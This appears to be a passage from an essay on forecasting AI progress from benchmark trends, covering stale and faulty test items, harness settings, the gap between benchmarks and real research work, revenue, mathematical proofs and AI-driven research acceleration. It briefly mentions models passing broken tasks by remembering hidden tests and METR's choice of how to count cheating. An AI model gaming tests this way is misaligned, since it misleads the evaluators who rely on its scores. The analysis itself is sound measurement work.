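Even without leaks, a score measures performance on questions from a particular period. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (October 2026), Thomas, Block and Goldblum measured how quickly such scores go out of date. They ran 19 versions of open models on 12 datasets of dated questions, on subjects such as patents, court decisions, medical research and software vulnerabilities, and used each model's score on one year's questions to predict its score on a later year's. The predictions got worse as the gap between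 the years grew.

On these datasets the errors were small. The average of all earlier years missed the next year's score by 3.1 points, while the latest year alone missed it by 2.0. The effect was much larger on LiveCodeBench, where Thomas and colleagues used published results of 28 other models on 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. A score on one-month-old problems missed the next month's score by 8.2 points on average, and a score on problems 12 months old missed by 18.7. (For these two figures they merged related models into 20 families.)

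Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation. Predicting from the latest month instead of the average of all earlier months cut the error by 45% over all the LiveCodeBench data, and by 39% when the data included only problems published after each model's training data ended. So the problems themselves must have changed, perhaps in difficulty or subject. It's also hard to predict whether scores will rise or fall on newer questions. GPT-5.6 did worse on newer questions about scientific citations but better on newer questions about the news.

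These results matter for trends on benchmarks that keep adding questions. If last year's best model was tested on last year's problems and this year's best model on this year's, the difference between their scores reflects both progress in AI and changes in the problems. Testing both models on the same problems, ideally ones newer than either model's training data, removes the effect of changing the problems. The results don't measure the error in forecasts of future models, because they come from testing fixed models on newer questions.

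### What did the audits of faulty questions find?

OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair doesn't need. For instance, one task's tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One such task was based on a repair to the sympy library that fixed three problems, but its description covered only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

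The audit covered only tasks that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If these tasks were all unsolvable, the highest possible score would be about 84%, slightly above the record of 80.9% at the end of 2025 and below the 88% that the AI Digest respondents had expected.

But the ceiling isn't firm. Epoch AI had found that models had collectively solved 87% of the tasks, so they must have solved some of the faulty ones. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 by itself solved 31 tasks that were almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning included the fact that the Django project had added it around version 4.1. A programmer who knows Django well might remember that too, so this is weaker evidence of contamination than a repair reproduced from memory. But a model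 that has memorized the repair can easily solve a task that is hopeless from the description alone, so contamination can raise the ceiling.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews found 249 to be broken (34.1%).

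If all the broken tasks were unsolvable, no model could score above 73%, even on the lower count of broken tasks. The record of 80.3% therefore includes at least 7.7 points from broken tasks. Tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes make up only 4.1% of the benchmark on the same count, so models must also have passed tasks with other faults, by guessing or remembering what the hidden tests required. A forecaster who simply lowered the ceiling to 70% would have been wrong, because faulty tasks can raise scores as well as lower them.

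Estimates of FrontierMath's error rate kept rising. An early second review of a random sample by mathematicians found errors in about 5% of problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* cautiously assumed 10%. The AI-assisted review of May 2026 raised the figure to about a third, and Epoch AI announced errors in 42% after human reviewers had finished.

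The low estimate of errors had affected a forecast of what AI could solve. In October 2025, at least one model had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or 57%. Epoch AI guessed that unlimited further attempts would raise this to at most 70%. After setting aside 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time. But the later correction changed or removed 128 problems in these tiers, about as many as the 125 that no model had solved. The two groups needn't be the same, since models may have solved some of the faulty problems, but many of the problems that looked too hard were probably faulty.

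Correcting a test creates a break in the series. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected problems, while their ranking stayed similar. Suppose a third of a test's problems are unsolvable, last year's best model scored 40% on the old version, and this year's best scores 85% on the corrected one. Treating the two scores as one series makes the logit rise by 2.14. But last year's model solved 60% of the sound problems, so it would probably score about 60% on the corrected test, and the logit would then rise by only 1.33. The trend line through the original two scores is therefore about 1.6 times as steep as it should be. Running last year's model on the corrected test would measure its score directly, without any assumption about the errors.

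### How much do the test settings matter?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, came out on the same day and differ mainly because of the harness. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and summarises long histories instead of losing them. The two runs also used different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons. ARC Prize published the full set of results, and this table shows four of them.

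| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, scores in the two harnesses differ by 36 points. Changing the effort setting changes the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness, but only about 3 in the Provider Adapter. More effort doesn't always help, since the model scored higher in the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little.

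A cost limit of $20,000 would also have changed the record by excluding every result from the standard harness. Those runs each cost at least $26,000, while the 99.9% run cost about $19,000.

Mixing harnesses can distort a trend. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard harness, and many reports, including TNW's at first, compared this with Astra's 99.9%. In logits, the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% is about three times as large as the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%. Sol's score also depended on the harness. When OpenAI kept Sol's earlier reasoning and summarised long histories, its score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran that test on its own model, but the explanation is plausible: the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out each game again at every step.

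OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers get. ARC Prize keeps its standard harness so that it tests every company's models the same way, but it now also reports scores from the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter is the better guide to what AI can do in practice, but keeping the same harness matters more for measuring a trend.

FrontierMath has had smaller changes of this kind. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 scored 25% when it could use 100,000 tokens per problem and 29% with ten times as many. It had exceeded the lower limit on only 3% of the problems, so at least part of the 4-point gain was chance. The limit is now a million tokens, so the newest results differ from the oldest in both the questions and the token limit. Testers also choose how to count cheating, and METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on that choice.

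### What should a forecaster check before fitting a trend?

1. Record the conditions of every score: the version of the test, the harness, the effort setting, the limits on tokens and cost, and who ran it. Where these differ, use a score from a repeat run under the same conditions, or fit separate lines.
2. Compare the release date of the test with the end of each model's training data, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends for audits of contamination. If only the later models could have seen the questions, the slope is suspect.
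3. Look for a fresh, altered or private version of the test that both an early and a late model have taken, and see whether the gap between the versions has grown.
4. Ask experts to check a sample of the tasks that no model solves, before deciding on a ceiling. They should also check some tasks that models pass, because an audit of failures can't find tests that are too lenient.
5. Fit the line again without each doubtful score. If a single one changes the forecast a lot, as the choice of starting score did for FrontierMath, give a range that covers the different results.

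## Does a predicted score tell us what AI will do in real work?

Even if a forecaster removes every distortion from her trend and correctly predicts the frontier score for 2028, she still won't know whether a system with that score can do the work she has in mind. That depends on construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. For example, an arithmetic test written in difficult English partly measures reading, so a pupil's mark can rise because her English has improved.

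A benchmark used for forecasting must also remain valid until the forecast date. A programming test may rank today's models by their usefulness to programmers and still give a misleading forecast for 2028 if AI developers improve the tested skills faster than the other skills the job requires.

### How do test tasks differ from work?

When a programmer adds a new payment method to an online shop, she may first have to find out what the shop wants, and Lee points out that goals can change while people work on a project. She draws on knowledge of the code's history that a newcomer lacks, and she has to talk to the bank and the accounts department. Colleagues may disagree about whether she did the job well, and a faulty payment page costs the shop money. A test version of the job would state exactly what the code must do and include everything a newcomer needs to know. It would involve nobody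 else, a program would mark it, and a failed attempt would cost nothing.

METR warns that a time horizon of eight hours doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* notes that people still wrote their own emails, even though most emails take less than an hour to write and the best AI system then available could do hour-long tasks about half the time. Missing context probably explains part of this, since a reply that takes five minutes to type may depend on months of dealings with the recipient.

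Marcus objects that we can't learn anything about dependable work from a 50% success rate. But an agent that fails half the time can still save time if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose a person can do a task in 60 minutes. If giving the agent instructions and checking its result takes 15 minutes, the expected human time falls to 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes. If instructing and checking takes 40 minutes, the expected time is 70 minutes, and the person would be faster doing the task alone.

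In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kirgis, Schwartz and their team tested agents on work without clear goals or automatic marking. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days, thousands of dollars of credit and their own computing power to answer them. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

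The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. When their own automatic reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. They finished with more than half of the credit unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, a forecaster who concluded from AI's RE-Bench score at the end of 2025 that agents could carry out a research project would have been wrong in both cases.

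GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, also had strong benchmark results, but thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes users' reactions as mostly negative. The model solves very hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. This is one blogger's reading of reactions from people who chose to comment, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had more work to do on making the new models pleasant to work with.

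### What do AI companies measure on their own work?

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published success rates for the tasks that its researchers give to AI agents. According to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded and estimates how long a person would have needed. The success rates exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. In the last six months the report covers, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

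A second report followed in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), with a revised method. It gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These tasks are less tidy than benchmark tasks because nobody chose them to be solvable, and some of the requests were probably unclear. But an AI system estimated both the outcome and how long a person would have taken, and OpenAI has an interest in its agents looking good.

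Success also varied a lot with the kind of work. The figures in this table come from OpenAI and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
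| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

Differences in task length may explain part of the spread, if looking after a training run takes less time than writing a serving system. But programming is at the bottom of the table, and it is the skill that AI benchmarks cover best. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives figures for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. No single benchmark score could represent all these kinds of work.

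### Naam's comparison

In November 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam compared the company data with the benchmark trend in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He put the 80% time horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. To estimate what the benchmarks would predict, he used a rule of thumb: among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with every five additional points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This gave horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real ones. The *AI 2027* scenario's forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100.

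Naam raised OpenAI's figure before making the comparison. Agents sometimes fail because a researcher gave them an ambiguous or impossible task, or because a tool broke, and he didn't want to count those failures against the model. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions. He describes adjusting only OpenAI's figure, which may partly explain why Google's 9 minutes looks worse.

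It is debatable whether he should remove these failures at all. Ignoring requests that nobody could have fulfilled makes sense when comparing models. But a forecast of how much work an agent will finish next year should include them, because people will keep making such requests.

The best reply to Naam is that METR's human times come from people who are new to the project. Naam accepts that an expert who knows the project well may be up to ten times as fast. At that ratio, a task METR lists at ten hours would take the company's own researcher one hour, so a ten-hour horizon on METR's scale would be a one-hour horizon on the company's. Dividing the gaps by ten leaves a factor of about 3 for OpenAI and 4 for Google. Ten is the upper end of the estimate, however, so the remaining gaps are probably larger.

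The nine-hour figure is also projected rather than measured. Naam's version of METR's chart ends with the Mythos preview, at an 80% horizon of four hours (METR reported about three in May 2026), and his rule extends the relation well past that. Some of the gap could therefore come from an error in the projection rather than a difference between tests and real work.

Others dispute what the comparison implies for AI research as a whole. METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that its models' capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (range 1.3 to 3 times). thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's own work on research. Agents that often need help can evidently still save researchers a lot of time.

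Naam answers that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano can explain much of the acceleration by faster growth in spending and other inputs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports no significant acceleration of the company's research from end to end. METR measured Anthropic's progress on a capability index made up of benchmark scores. If AI agents are especially good at research that raises benchmark scores, the index will overstate what they add elsewhere.

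### Is the gap constant or growing?

Even if AI systems do much better on benchmarks than in real work, a forecaster can still use benchmarks to predict real work as long as the ratio between the two stays constant. Suppose the benchmark horizon is 32 times the horizon on real work, and both double every four months. Since 32 is 2⁵, real work is five doublings behind, or 20 months. The forecaster can extend the benchmark trend and add 20 months to every date.

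If the gap grows, a fixed delay can't account for it. The table starts with a benchmark horizon of 8 hours and a real-work horizon of 15 minutes. In the third column, the real-work horizon also doubles every four months. In the fourth, it doubles every eight months, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| Time from now | Benchmark | Work, constant gap | Work, growing gap | Size of the growing gap |
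|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 32x |
| 1 year | 64 hours | 2 hours | 42 minutes | 91x |
| 2 years | 512 hours | 16 hours | 2 hours | 256x |
| 3 years | 4,096 hours | 128 hours | 5.7 hours | 724x |

Agents can do 8-hour jobs at work after 20 months if the gap is constant, but after 40 months if it grows, and each further doubling of job length adds four months to the delay. After three years, agents can do jobs more than 20 times as long with a constant gap as with a growing one, even though the benchmark forecast is the same and correct in both cases.

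Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon on real work rose far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. Applying METR's time-horizon formula to OpenAI's published percentages gives a rough check over a slightly longer period, with the two classes of task set at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints.

| OpenAI's own tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
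|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6x | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3x | 19 months |

A benchmark horizon that doubles every four months grows 3.4-fold in seven months. In the row for 50% success, the real-work horizon grew almost as fast, and the gap widened by only about 30%. In the row for 80% success, it grew much more slowly, because the agents improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the fitted curve.

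The second row is much less reliable than the first. No success rate in the data is anywhere near 80%, so the formula has to extrapolate to tasks far shorter than the ones it was fitted to. Depending on how the four percentages were rounded, the change in the 80% figure could be anything from a fall of a quarter to more than a doubling. It is therefore partly luck that the October figure equals Naam's adjusted one. Rounding affects the 50% figure less, with growth between about 2.2 and 3.3 times.

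Changes in the tasks make both rows harder to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from what researchers choose to delegate. If they have learned which jobs an agent can manage, the real horizon has grown more slowly than it seems. But OpenAI's September report says researchers delegated longer and higher-level work as the year went on, and harder jobs within each class would hide some of the progress.

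There is also reason to expect the gap between benchmark scores and performance in real work to grow, because benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on those tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

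The evidence favours a growing gap for work that has to be reliable, and a nearly constant one for work where it is acceptable for half the attempts to fail. That evidence covers only seven months at one company, because Google's chart covers a single period and can't show whether the gap is changing. For a forecast of one to three years, 20 months is a reasonable low end for the delay at 80% success, unless most of the gap comes from METR's human times. If experts are ten times as fast as METR's testers, the remaining factor of 3.3 corresponds to a delay of only about seven months.

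### More code, but how much more software?

An agent that does its task well may still add little to the final product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026).

Releases can lag this far behind because writing code is only part of making software. Suppose coding takes 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77 of the original, so a team can release 1.3 times as often. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only 1 / 0.64 = 1.6 times as often. The 36% is an assumption, chosen to make the two results fit together, and the 2.8 comes from Demirer and colleagues' 180% increase, which is the top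 of a range. Whatever the exact share, the time spent on other work limits how much faster coding can speed up releases.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, describes the same pattern in industry. He writes that AI now produces almost all the code at many companies, but that these companies ship software moderately faster and it's unclear whether users are better off. He expects AI research to follow the same pattern, with people doing the work that nobody can specify as a task.

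When a forecaster writes a capability claim, Y should therefore name the stage that matters. A programming score might support a forecast of how much code AI will write in 2028. To forecast the number of useful products, she would also need to know how long the testing, decisions and sales take, and whether AI is speeding those up too. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified. That loss occurs at an earlier stage, so she would need to account for it as well.

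### Why did forecasters underestimate revenue?

The AI Digest respondents were roughly right about several benchmarks, but their most striking mistake was to expect only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). This underestimate contrasts with all the evidence so far, which suggests that benchmarks make AI look more useful than it is.

Epoch AI considered whether an error in the survey or confusion among respondents could explain why the revenue forecasts were too low. The survey gave respondents a starting value of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. The correct value for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold. Some respondents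 may have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, but few of their written explanations show signs of this.

Other forecasts of AI revenue have also been too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which predicted too fast a pace in most other respects, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of the year may turn out to be too high.

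High revenue is compatible with mediocre success rates, because a customer who can easily check results gains from an agent that often fails. OpenAI's own researchers seem to value such agents. When agents were completing fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep them for three months. The median answers were 40% of the team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Nobody had to make the trade, so the researchers could easily have exaggerated, but their answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that a 16-minute horizon means 16 minutes' worth of value.

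Revenue also has a validity problem, because a company that is only trying out agents pays the same prices as one that has reorganised around them. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters expected. The AI Digest respondents overestimated one real-world effect. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

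### Open problems in mathematics

The largest underestimate was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

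Nobody has formally validated that result yet, and Todd thinks doing so could take several years. By October, OpenAI was also claiming to have solved hundreds of other open problems. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) presents 722 manuscripts, many of them with proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors.

Then, in November, a claimed proof appeared of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture more than 160 years old about the distribution of prime numbers. thezvi's *AI #196* credits the proof to Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge, and says Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. If Lean accepts a proof, people don't have to check its steps themselves. They do have to check that the statement it proves is really the Riemann Hypothesis and that the proof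 adds no assumptions of its own. This is much less work than reading the proof, but a mistake in either check would make the result worthless.

Some of these claims are much more reliable than others today. The Lean proofs among OpenAI's manuscripts and the reported Lean proof from Anthropic are the most reliable, while the Navier–Stokes claim has not yet been checked. But if the Riemann proof holds, the researchers' forecast would look far too late even if the Navier–Stokes claim failed.

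We can't tell how often AI succeeds from a list of solved problems, because the list leaves out the failures. On FrontierMath Erdős, where the number of problems attempted is known, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 conjectures. So a forecast that AI will solve *some* famous problem by a given date is very different from a forecast that it will solve a particular one.

Todd had given a major result of this kind a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He explains that he hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast. He had also underestimated how well those scores would carry over to research, because he expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

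Proving theorems is real work, but it resembles a benchmark more closely than almost any other job does. An open conjecture has an exact statement, and Lean can check a proof of it. Most of the context is in published papers, and an agent can work without waiting for colleagues. A thousand wrong attempts do no harm if the next one yields a proof that Lean accepts. These similarities are probably why a benchmark was a better guide than the experts to AI's ability to prove theorems.

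## Will the present trend hold until 2029?

Any three-year forecast depends on the rate of progress, which has changed before. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did earlier. A forecaster in late 2026 has to judge whether the faster rate will continue, fall or rise again.

### The bend of 2024

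Epoch AI looked for the bend in data on 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. It fitted one straight line to the records, then two joined lines, trying 5,000 dates for the join. The two lines fitted best when they joined on 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it.

A trend with a bend always fits the data at least as well as a single straight line, so Epoch AI compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard measures that penalise extra parameters. AIC favoured the bend by 13.5 to one and BIC by 5.7 to one. In 2,000 random redraws of the data, AIC favoured the bend 90% of the time and BIC about 80%. The size of the speed-up is less certain, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

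The slow period before the bend is largely due to one year in which the record score barely rose. In the same data, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the record thirteen months later was only 127.3. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 115 to 133, so the true gain over those months is unknown.

Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models, but the 90% interval for the date of the bend ends in August 2024, and the first of these models came out in September. This is probably because the fit required the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump, the joined lines can fit it only by steepening before it happens.

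In a second analysis, from April 2026, Epoch AI did allow for a jump. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, using only older data each time, and checked the predictions against results up to a year later. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning models and for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, although that test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well as the separate lines, so the analysis doesn't show whether the rate of improvement is fast but steady or still rising.

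*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* suggests, more sceptically, that the bend in both the ECI and the time horizon could come from the tests, because people design benchmarks in response to the models they have. WeirdML's straight line fits this, but it also fits Epoch AI's explanation that companies have not aimed their recent training at tasks like WeirdML's.

Todd averaged the two rates in his early forecasts. On the ECI, the average is 11.9 points a year. If the faster rate holds, a forecast using that average would be 3.6 points too low after one year and 11 points too low after three. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected this, by the end of 2025. Giving each rate its own probability is better, because the average may be a rate that neither side expects.

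### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The main evidence for a further rise is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It estimates that progress has roughly doubled (range 1.3 to 3 times) and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration.

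The doubling comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted by thezvi. Anthropic's latest published figure was about 1.7. According to Globaia, METR's is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. AP reports that METR warned it might be overstating the acceleration. The speed-up may be limited to well-specified tasks, or Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress.

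Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some of the remaining evidence is weak. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing, and because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. If staff are 12 times as productive and progress has only doubled, something other than their working speed must be limiting progress.

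METR has a better argument for AI's role because it was able to rule out one of the main alternative explanations. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Mythos might owe its high scores to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. METR saw the compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

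Other inputs, such as more staff or more experiments, could also explain the acceleration. Imas and Garicano trace much of it to spending and other inputs, but according to Naam, their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed. If AI caused most of the acceleration, better models will speed up research further, but if spending did, progress will keep its pace only while spending keeps growing as fast.

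Naam also says that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough check. Claude 3 Opus had an ECI of 126.6 in February 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 146.4 in September 2025, a rise of 12.5 points a year. The best public model in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had 167. If Anthropic had only matched that score by then, its scores would have risen by about 22 points a year, almost 1.8 times its earlier rate. Uncertainty in Sonnet 4.5's score alone means the ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.5. Catching up could therefore account for most of the acceleration that METR measured, and its effect would end once Anthropic had drawn level.

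Public models show no doubling in the rate of progress. The top public score rose 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year, which is close to the rate since 2024. thezvi accepts that public models don't show a general acceleration, apart from a possible jump at Mythos, and relies on unreleased models as evidence for one. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, so if the acceleration is real and other companies share it, public scores should begin to show it in 2027.

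People close to the work disagree about how much AI has already accelerated AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, while Naam says the company expects to reach a doubling soon. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it's hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his reply, in which he promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

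METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months. It also said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. A forecast for 2029 extends two years beyond that 12-month period.

### What could slow progress down?

If training compute keeps growing 5x a year, the largest training run of 2029 will use 125 times as much compute as the largest of 2026. Even if the price of compute halved every two years, that run would cost about 44 times as much. It would also need enough chips and power. In May, Todd saw signs that compute prices might be rising, though he thinks this is what one would expect if algorithms were improving faster than the supply of chips was growing.

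Further progress from reinforcement learning may also require much more compute. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, argues that reinforcement learning needs far more additional compute than pre-training does for the same gain, and that companies could make the first large increases only because they started from almost nothing. Notes in Epoch AI's data support the second point. According to these notes, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about 10% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. For xAI's Grok 4, released three months later, a slide from the launch implied that the two amounts were equal.

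When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold adds about 9% to total training compute. When it uses as much as pre-training, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Yet more than a year after Grok 4, the ECI was still rising at about 16 points a year. Either companies have found other sources of progress or the expected slowdown hasn't started.

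Companies could also slow down on purpose. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. At 15 points a year, each month without progress would lower an ECI forecast by 1.25 points, so even a six-month halt would matter less by 2029 than a lasting change in the rate. Companies might also keep training models but delay releasing them, and public scores would then understate what AI can do.

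### The index in September 2029

The table extends the index from 167 in September 2026 at five constant rates. This is simple arithmetic, not a published forecast.

| Points a year | Where the rate comes from | March 2027 | September 2027 | September 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Models without reasoning, since September 2024 | 170 | 173 | 185 |
| 8.3 | Frontier before April 2024 | 171 | 175 | 192 |
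| 14 | Frontier since September 2024 | 174 | 181 | 209 |
| 16 | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 175 | 183 | 215 |
| 30 | Twice a recent rate of 15 | 182 | 197 | 257 |

The rates of 6 and 14 come from Epoch AI, which finds that the frontier has advanced in a straight line since the first reasoning models. The last row makes the strong assumption that METR's doubling at one company applies to the whole frontier. It isn't an upper limit, though, because it leaves out any further acceleration.

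If progress slowed from 15 points a year to its earlier rate of 8.3, the forecast for 2029 would fall by 20 points, about the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If the rate instead doubled to 30 points a year, the forecast would rise by 45 points, more than the frontier gained between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

No current test can show what a system at 209 or 257 could do. Even on WeirdML, where scores rise slowly, the ECI's equation gives about 98% for a model at 192, about 99% for one at 209 and practically 100% for one at 257, so the slowest and fastest futures would produce almost the same score. Second Thoughts pointed out in 2025 that nobody could forecast how the AIs of 2027 would score on benchmarks hard enough to challenge them, because those benchmarks didn't exist yet.

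Converting the points into working time doesn't solve the problem. By Naam's rule of thumb, the 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points, which puts OpenAI's models at roughly nine hours today. At 192 points the horizon would be about seven working weeks, at 209 about one and a half working years, and at 257 more than 1,000. Nobody has timed a person on such a task, and the figure is better evidence of the rule's limits than of what AI will be able to do. Ho and colleagues' forecast for October 2028 has a milder form of the same weakness.

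### What do forecasters expect for 2027 to 2029?

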